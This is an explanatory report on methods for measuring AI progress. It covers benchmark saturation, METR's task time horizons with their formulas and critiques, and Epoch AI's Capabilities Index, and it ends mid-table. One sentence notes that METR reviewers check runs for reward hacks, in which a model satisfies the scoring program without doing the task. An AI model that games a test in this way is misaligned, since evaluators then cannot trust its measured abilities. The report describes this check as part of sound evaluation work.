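# Measuring AI progress: time horizons, capability indices, compute and biological anchors

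## What a measure of AI progress has to do

Artificial intelligence (AI) models can do far more than they could a few years ago, and researchers, companies and governments want to know how fast they are improving. They usually measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. Benchmarks have influenced the field for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that in 1987 a speech benchmark from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency showed the best AI doing no better than simple statistical methods. The result contributed to about 25 years of low interest and funding. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, and set off the present boom.

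A benchmark score works well enough for comparing two models released within a few months of each other, but poorly for measuring a trend across ten years of models.

### Why raw scores cannot show long-run progress

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test of subjects from history to genetics to international law. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) tracks models' scores on it. When MMLU appeared in 2020, the older model GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 had the top score of 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that answered every question correctly would not score much above 93%.

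These figures show a gain of 42.5 points up to GPT-4 and then less than four points over the next two years, because MMLU had run out of questions on which a better model could do better. AI was still improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that MMLU's lead author helped to write, the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires that the top models' scores be statistically indistinguishable and near the benchmark's ceiling. When the top models cluster at a low score, Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation instead, because a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

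They also built an index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the amount by which chance alone would move it. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the standard error and close to 0 when it is large. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 88%. The formula treats the test as if it had 100 questions, the square root of its real length, so that a few enormous tests do not dominate the results. The standard error is then about 4.4 points, R is 0.45 and the index is 0.82. If the fifth-best model had scored 80%, R would be 2 and the index 0.02.

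Of the 60 language benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of 0.7 or higher, including 14 at 0.9 or higher. That count depends on the choice to use the square root of the test's length, since using the full length can only lower the index. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full length, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same band out of five. The index also depends mainly on the gap between the top scores and doesn't require those scores to be high, so some of the 29 may be stagnant rather than saturated. Saturation therefore seems common, but the study gives much weaker support for the claim that it affects half of all benchmarks.

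Saturation was most consistently associated with a benchmark's age and number of questions. Older benchmarks were more saturated and longer ones less so, although the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to tell whether it helps.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains why benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Any benchmark mixes easier and harder items, and models solve the easier ones first. Once every leading model answers an item correctly, that item can't show which model is better. As the useful items run out, researchers have to keep writing new tests.

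This replacement creates another difficulty, because models from different years are tested on different benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models report no score on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Saturation may not be the only reason, since a developer may also drop a test because of its cost or an unflattering result. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers only about a fifth of the possible pairings, even after they excluded every model with three results or fewer.

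Running every model on every test would not close the gap either. Ho and colleagues point out that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially better. The far stronger models o1 and o3 would both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. The limited range of existing tests also makes forecasting harder. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* observes that nobody can predict the benchmark scores of the AIs of 2035, because nobody has yet written benchmarks hard enough to challenge them.

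A long-run measure therefore has to put GPT-2 and GPT-5.6 on one scale, even though no single ordinary test can distinguish both of them from models of similar ability. Measuring the speed of progress also requires distances along that scale to be meaningful.

### What AI can do, what goes into it, and how much would be enough

Two measures of AI capability are attempts to meet these demands. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research group in Berkeley, proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025): the time humans take to complete tasks that METR predicts a model has a 50% chance of completing. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set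 a record ECI score of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

Both are output measures based on test results, so they can saturate too. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that its task set included relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they track were becoming harder to measure.

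An input measure counts the computation that goes into a model, so it doesn't rely on tests. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training is the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running continuously for 100 days, would supply about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

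Running compute, which engineers usually call inference compute, is the number of FLOP a finished model uses to produce answers. The developer pays for a training run once, but running compute adds up with every question. The amount used can also change the answers. Ho and colleagues' list of capability scores includes entries such as "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64K thinking)", where the figure in brackets limits how much reasoning text the model may write before it replies. A score therefore belongs to a model with a particular running budget, and training compute alone does not determine it. A chip's speed in FLOP/s does not determine how well it runs a model either, and Bogaart and colleagues note that performance at running models can improve by much more than raw speed suggests.

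Training compute is a useful input measure because a developer can calculate it before the model exists and it has no upper limit. *Forecasting*, part of an online text on AI safety, cites an Epoch AI estimate from 2023 that the compute used for frontier models had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2010. But a count of FLOP doesn't measure how capable the resulting model is. Better training methods produce more capability from the same number of FLOP, so some researchers prefer effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date.

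A rising score or FLOP count doesn't show how far AI is from human level. A forecaster also needs an estimate of how much input would be enough to get there. Biological anchors estimate the compute needed, based on a brain, a human lifetime, the genome or evolution. Each anchor marks a point on the compute scale rather than measuring an existing model, and the forecaster then estimates when somebody could afford that much compute.

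Such forecasts are often about when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this definition is based on effects on the world, anyone who forecasts transformative AI from test scores or training FLOP also has to assume what effects a system with a given score or amount of training would have.

### Ranks, Celsius and Kelvin

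A score of 174 means little unless the reader knows what kind of scale it uses. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which uses of their numbers are valid.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race show who beat whom, but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts of the thing measured, so going from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 °C to 30 °C. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is only a convention. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 50 and 68. A ratio scale has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one value is twice another. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, and on it the two temperatures are about 283 and 293, so the warmer one is about 3.5% hotter.

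Many ordinary claims about AI depend on these distinctions. "This model is better than that one" requires only that models can be ranked. "Progress sped up in 2024" compares the gain in one year with the gain in another, so it requires an interval scale. The claim that one model is "twice as capable" as another requires a ratio scale.

Training compute is a ratio scale of computation, and task length in hours is a ratio scale of time, but neither is necessarily a ratio scale, or even an interval scale, of capability. A model that scores 40% on a test has answered twice as many questions correctly as one that scores 20%, but that doesn't make it twice as able. Stevens's own table, reprinted in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores under ordinal scales, along with street numbers and the hardness of minerals. It lists standard scores, which restate a raw score as a distance from the average,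 under interval scales, but with a question mark.

### The logistic curve

The time horizon and the ECI both use the logistic curve to turn test results into a long-run scale. The curve, shaped like a stretched S, converts the gap between a model's ability and a task's difficulty into a chance of success. That chance stays near 0% while the model's ability is far below the task's difficulty, rises steeply when the two are close, and levels off just under 100% when ability is far above difficulty. For a gap of *x* units, the chance is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), where e is about 2.72.

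| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1 to 2.7 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| +1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| +2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |

Each further unit multiplies the odds by the same 2.72 but adds less and less to the percentage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits one such curve to each model, using the time a human expert needs as the measure of a task's difficulty. Ho and colleagues place a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty on a common scale. A model scores 50% when the two are equal, and a separate number for each benchmark sets how steep its curve is.

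The curve is useful for measuring progress because it stretches both ends of the percentage scale. Going from 88% to 95% counts as one unit, the same as going from 50% to 73%, so the last few points on an ageing benchmark no longer look trivial. But the curve also stretches noise. On a test of 100 questions, two more correct answers add 0.08 of a unit for a model that starts at 50 and more than half a unit for one that starts at 95. A further problem is that the simplest curve runs from 0% to 100%. Ho and colleagues note that faulty questions can keep scores below 100%, as they do on MMLU, and that guessing alone yields 25% on a four-option test. The curve can join benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, but it cannot make a saturated benchmark informative again.

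### Five questions for any measure

Time horizons, capability indices, compute and biological anchors all turn a sprawling development into one number. Their users disagree on five points.

1. Does capability have one dimension or several? If one model writes better code and another reads images better, can a single number rank them, and who decides how much each skill counts?
2. Do equal steps mean equal progress? Ten points on an index, a doubling of task length and a tenfold increase in compute might each stand for the same advance wherever on the scale they occur, or for quite different ones.
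3. Does measured capability carry over to real work? Most benchmark tasks are, as Lee puts it, "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified", and much of what people do at work is none of these.
4. Can one measure be converted into another? Someone who knows that training compute will grow tenfold would like to know how much longer a time horizon to expect, and how far the conversion holds beyond the models that supplied the data.
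5. How have the forecasts fared? People have used each of these measures to predict dates or scores, and some of those dates have now passed.

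## The case for task time horizons

METR's time horizon places every model on a scale of seconds, minutes and hours. GPT-2, released in 2019, has a 50% time horizon of about two seconds, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached about 27 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and explains why METR chose human time as the unit.

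### Why human time

Task time horizons are meant to be understandable to people who haven't seen the test. A score of 65% on a set of programming problems means little to an outsider, but most people have some idea of what a competent engineer gets done in two hours.

METR also needed a scale that covered both GPT-2 and today's models. When the tasks become too easy for models, METR can write longer ones and still report results in the same unit of time.

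Human time also allows comparisons between very different kinds of work. The philosopher Toby Ord calls it a common currency in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). But the time a task takes a person doesn't always match how hard it is for a model. Ord notes that models struggle with some simple spatial puzzles, yet quickly complete other work that would take a person an extremely long time.

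Human task time is a useful unit only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, and they generally are. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained roughly 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. Individual tasks can still be much easier or harder for models than their human time predicts.

Item response theory, a family of statistical methods, uses test-takers' answers to estimate their ability and the difficulty of the test items together. METR uses the same curve but measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. A model's horizon therefore doesn't change when another model is added to the data, but any error in the human times causes an error in the horizon.

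### Tasks, people and runs

For the original paper, METR assembled 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six were new questions about single steps in a programmer's work, such as which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Each takes a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 came from HCAST, a set of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. The remaining seven were machine learning research problems from RE-Bench that take about eight hours each.

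A typical nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A typical 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a script that does it. One eight-hour task is to make an existing program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips. A computer program scores every task.

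METR then measured how long people take, using skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the models and earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR's own staff timed the very short tasks in a separate app, because the normal setup adds seconds of overhead. Altogether, people spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

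METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* times. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. A few attempts take much longer than the rest, and the geometric mean gives them less influence. Kwa and colleagues found that it also predicted models' performance better.

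METR treated two groups of tasks differently. People had eight hours for each RE-Bench task, so METR set the length of each at eight hours and the pass mark at the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours on it. METR had no successful timed attempt at 21 HCAST tasks, so researchers estimated their lengths.

The models attempt the same tasks, running as agents in a program called a scaffold that lets them run commands, read the results and try again. METR originally ran each model about eight times on each task and now runs it six times, according to its results page. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Reviewers check for reward hacks, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

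Some tasks are closely related, such as crosswords of different sizes. METR groups these into families and gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

### The formula, with an example

For each model METR fits a logistic curve to these results:

logit(*p*) = α − β · log<sub>2</sub>(*t*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes in minutes, and *p* is the model's chance of success. The logit of *p* is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Since log<sub>2</sub>(1) is zero, α is the model's log-odds of success on a one-minute task. The slope β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The fitting procedure finds the α and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

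Suppose a model has α = 3.6 and β = 0.6. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so 3.6 = 0.6 · log<sub>2</sub>(*t*) and log<sub>2</sub>(*t*) = 6. The 50% time horizon is therefore 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64 minutes. At an 80% chance, the odds are 4 to 1 and ln 4 is about 1.39, so log<sub>2</sub>(*t*) = (3.6 − 1.39) / 0.6, or about 3.7. The 80% time horizon is therefore about 13 minutes.

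| Human time | Log-odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3.6 | 97% |
| 4 minutes | 2.4 | 92% |
| 13 minutes | 1.4 | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | −1.2 | 23% |
| 17 hours | −2.4 | 8% |

A better model with α = 4.2 and the same slope would have a horizon of 128 minutes. Adding β to α always doubles the horizon.

The slope determines how far apart the two horizons are. With α = 7.2 and β = 1.2, the 50% horizon would still be 64 minutes, but the 80% horizon would be about 29 minutes. The fivefold gap in the first example is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

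### What a five-hour horizon means

About nine months after the paper came out, Thomas Kwa, its first author, wrote a note for METR on the method's limits. Kwa still believed the core results but thought many people overstated their precision and drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support.

Kwa describes a model's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that the model can replace with a 50% success rate. A horizon of five hours therefore describes how hard a task is for a person, not how long the model can work alone. METR explains that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

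METR measures a task's length by its serial work, meaning work that people can't trivially split up. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

The 50% is an average across tasks, so a model can reliably complete some tasks at its horizon and reliably fail others. METR looked at how GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

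Kwa also warns against using a model's time horizon to decide which jobs to hand over to it. Some work is worth automating only if the success rate exceeds 98%, because mistakes have serious consequences or the work is hard to check. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the degree of automation. A model that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer.

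A 99% horizon would be more useful for such work, but METR can't measure one with its present tasks. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If faulty tasks capped scores at 98%, METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model.

A time horizon also depends on the kind of work being measured. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Horizons in other fields can differ by orders of magnitude.

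### Three rounds of results

The original paper, as revised to include OpenAI's o3, covers models from 2019 to early 2025. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which on such a plot means exponential growth. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, o1's was 39 minutes and o3's was 110 minutes. On average, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. An exponential curve fitted the data far better than a linear or hyperbolic one. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

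The researchers sorted 31 failed runs from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 from o1 by cause of failure to see what had changed. Twelve of the GPT-4 failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two of the o1 failures. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, though the tasks it failed were harder. Recovering from mistakes should matter more in longer tasks, so the comparison gives some reason to think that the time horizon tracks a real change in how models work.

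In January 2026 METR released a larger task set, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total to 228, and revised 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. When METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones.

| Model | Original estimate | Version 1.1 | 95% interval, version 1.1 |
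|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | 1.6–7.5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min |

These shifts made recent growth look faster. On the new tasks, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the original tasks. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days on both task sets, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so some of the apparent acceleration reflects the change in tasks.

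In the third round, on 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update also added more open-ended tasks, on which models remained weaker wherever the work required judgment.

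| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Version 1.1, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Version 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Version 1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days | 10-fold |

The November estimate shows slower growth than version 1.1's estimate for 2024 onwards, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown. The two estimates are based on different tasks, and a trend that starts in 2024 is based on few models. All three of the more recent estimates show much faster growth than the original paper's.

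### Too few long tasks

For most of 2025, the best models had time horizons of one to four hours. The post *how to game the metr plot* counts only 14 tasks of that length in METR's original data.

A rough calculation suggests that the true horizon could easily be almost twice as long as an estimate based on 14 tasks, or little more than half as long. If a model succeeds on half of the tasks, chance alone gives that 50% a standard error of about 13 percentage points. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, that corresponds to about nine-tenths of a doubling in task length.

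METR's curve also draws on shorter and longer tasks, which helps much more than repeating the runs. The GPT-5 results suggest that a model that succeeds at a task once tends to succeed again, so eight runs on 14 tasks provide far less information than 112 separate tasks.

METR reports this uncertainty. It draws task families, tasks and runs at random from its data, refits the curve, and repeats the process thousands of times. The published interval contains the middle 95% of the results. For Claude Opus 4.5, the original tasks gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa says that METR intends the error bars to be taken seriously, and has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Kwa also sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

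The upper limit is so high because few tasks are longer than the model's horizon. When a random draw leaves out the long tasks on which the model failed, little remains to bring the curve down. METR reduced the problem in version 1.1 by adding long tasks, and the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

The improvement didn't last. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after its predecessor. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally and looks at the tasks instead. Opus 4.6 was tested on 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. These results are good evidence that the model is very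 capable, but they can't distinguish a 10-hour horizon from a 30-hour one. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set at the time.

Kwa accepts much of the criticism about sample size. Writing and timing tasks is very expensive, so the team did only as much as a sound result required. In Kwa's view, this was enough because the slope of the long-run trend mattered more than any one model's horizon. The slope has smaller errors because all the models are tested on the same tasks. If those tasks are unusually easy, every model's horizon rises, but the growth rate changes little. Kwa became more worried as models came close to solving the whole task set.

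### How much the curve matters

When a model's time horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks in METR's set, the estimate starts to depend on which curve METR fits to the results. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) measures this effect using Opus 4.6.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
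| Treating every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Correcting for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Leaving out public tasks and correcting for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Oddly, the horizon falls by three hours when the model does better on easy tasks. A logistic curve gives a strong model an almost perfect chance of success on a task that takes seconds, but real models sometimes fail such tasks. Each failure counts heavily against a curve that put the chance of success at 99.9%, so the fitting procedure makes the whole curve shallower. Because there are no tasks above 30 hours to constrain the far end, the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. It also crosses 80% at a shorter one, so METR's method tends to overestimate the 50% horizon of the strongest models and underestimate their 80% horizon.

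METR had already found an outright mistake of the same kind. Until March 2026, its software included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Kwa anticipates this weakness in the note. A curve with two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the data separately, so Kwa recommends a more flexible curve, a spline, for anyone with enough tasks to support it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) have since fitted one in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR also tried about a dozen alternatives. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon, which is small compared with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A simpler curve that gave all models the same slope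 best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

A different worry is that developers could train, deliberately or by accident, on the tasks that are available online, which make up about 15% of the total. Removing them changes most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but lowers that of Opus 4.6 by 40%. METR traced nearly all of this fall to a handful of RE-Bench tasks. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 is also good at other tasks of this type, so the high scores may well be genuine. Even so, several hours of the best model's horizon depend on a few eight-hour tasks.

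### How long people really take

METR treats each task's length as known, but the lengths are rough estimates. Using tasks that several people completed, METR calculated that 80% of individual completion times fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. For lengths that researchers guessed, the factor is about four. Most of the longest tasks have guessed lengths. In version 1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 6 of 14 in the original set.

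Noise of this kind inflates the horizons of models that solve the tasks that appear longest, because those are disproportionately the tasks whose lengths METR overestimated. To estimate the effect, METR added extra noise to its data, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that Opus 4.6's true horizon might be 25 to 40% shorter, although METR warns against putting much trust in the exact figures. A cruder test, treating every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, shortened recent horizons by only 10 to 15%, so a few wildly overestimated tasks can't be the main reason for the long horizons.

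Leaving out failed attempts pushes in the opposite direction. Suppose three people try a task. One finishes in three hours and the other two give up after six. METR records a three-hour task, although most people would probably take longer. Kwa and colleagues left out failures because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, an interruption or the wrong expertise. The pay scheme also encouraged people to give up early and move on to another task. By the method used for models, the human participants had a time horizon of only about an hour and a half, which the researchers consider artificially low.

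*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on 29 November 2026, added the failed attempts back in, which raised models' horizons by 28 to 47%. Kwa had expected this, conceding in a note that counting a failed attempt of several hours as evidence of a longer task would increase the measured lengths. Kwa adds that using an arithmetic mean instead of a geometric one would raise averages by about 25%, while timing faster people, such as top engineers at AI companies, would lower them. Kwa defends the choices as reasonable and says that consistency matters most.

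METR's choice of whom to time can matter more than how it averages their times. Kwa and colleagues gave several real problems from one of METR's own software projects to both the staff who maintained it and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half, and the models failed it in about 30 runs. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

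### Why the trend is firmer than the numbers

ErnestScribbler also found that including the uncertainty in human task times widens the intervals around METR's published time horizons by 14%. If METR's timings were all too long or all too short, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

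If every task takes 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon is also 2.3 times as long. On a logarithmic plot, the whole line moves up and its slope doesn't change. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so the estimated date for reaching each horizon would be off by about eight months at the original pace and about four months at the November 2026 pace.

Errors that vary with task length are more dangerous, and METR found one. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems with completion times estimated by annotators. The horizon appeared to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. METR then timed contractors on four problems that the annotators had put at under 15 minutes. The contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Because the annotators had greatly underestimated the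 times for easy tasks, older models looked weaker than they were and progress looked faster.

Kwa replies that METR's tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error of this sort would hardly change the long-run doubling time. METR's noise correction for Opus 4.6 supports this. It lowers the model's time horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, which reduces the number of doublings since GPT-2's two seconds from 14.4 to 13.7, or by about 5%.

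The same noise correction matters more over a single year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about a year older than Opus 4.6, had a horizon of one hour, and the correction makes little difference to models of that age. The standard estimates give 3.6 doublings in the year between them, or one every 3.3 months, while the corrected estimate gives 2.9, or one every 4.1 months. Both are faster than the original rate of one every seven months, but how much faster depends on how long people need for tasks that hardly anyone has been timed on.

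In a note, Kwa relays a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that systematic errors in the longest tasks could lead METR to misjudge the acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises a related possibility that the available data couldn't test. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizon would be growing faster than METR reports.

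There is therefore strong evidence that time horizons on these tasks have grown exponentially since 2019, and good evidence that they have grown faster since 2023. The evidence is poor on which of two leading models has the longer horizon. The data also don't settle how horizons will grow in the future, because *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* shows that four statistical models fit the version 1.1 data equally well but give sharply different forecasts.

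### When tasks take weeks

Longer tasks would make the estimates more precise, but they are expensive to build and to time. They may also differ from short tasks in how easily people can divide the work. Cotra points out that several people couldn't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on everything before it. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to split. A month-long project often goes faster when several people take separate parts of it. Cotra suspects that many projects of several months are really collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

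If so, a model that can reliably do two weeks' work might keep making progress on a project of any size, with some copies planning and others doing the parts. Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on a large project benefit from an intuitive grasp of the whole, and dividing six months of work so cleanly that nobody needs that grasp might take two months.

Kwa also thinks the definition leaves unclear how much feedback the person being replaced would get. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who works for three years with regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works that long with none. None of METR's tasks involves interacting with another person, so the data can't support one reading over the other. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring the calendar time a large team would need instead of the hours one person would. A year of work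 would then count as a short task if it could be split neatly among 50 people, but a single proof that takes a mathematician a year would still count as a year.

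## The case for a single index built from many benchmarks

To measure a stronger model's time horizon, METR has to write longer tasks and pay people to do them. Epoch AI calculates its Capabilities Index from ordinary benchmark results, many of them already published by developers and benchmark authors, using a statistical model to combine them into one scale. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and some DeepMind researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch controls the index.

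### The equation

Ho and colleagues predict every score from three numbers:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>))

Here *m* is an AI model and *b* is a benchmark. *C*<sub>*m*</sub> is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI score, and *D*<sub>*b*</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The function σ is the logistic curve, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

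The slope, α<sub>*b*</sub>, sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. If all the questions on a test are about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to solving most of them over a small range of capability, so the slope is steep. A test that mixes easy and hard questions has a shallower slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The last row of the table applies the same formula to Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174.

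| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, but it stops being useful sooner.

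### Comparing models that never took the same test

The method depends on models with scores on more than one benchmark. For example, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 19% on FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI. Those two scores alone suggest that FrontierMath is much harder.

Such results connect two models. Suppose, for example, that both tests have a slope of 0.1 and only one model has taken both.

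| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | not tested |
| Linking model | 88% | 27% |
| Newer model | not tested | 73% |

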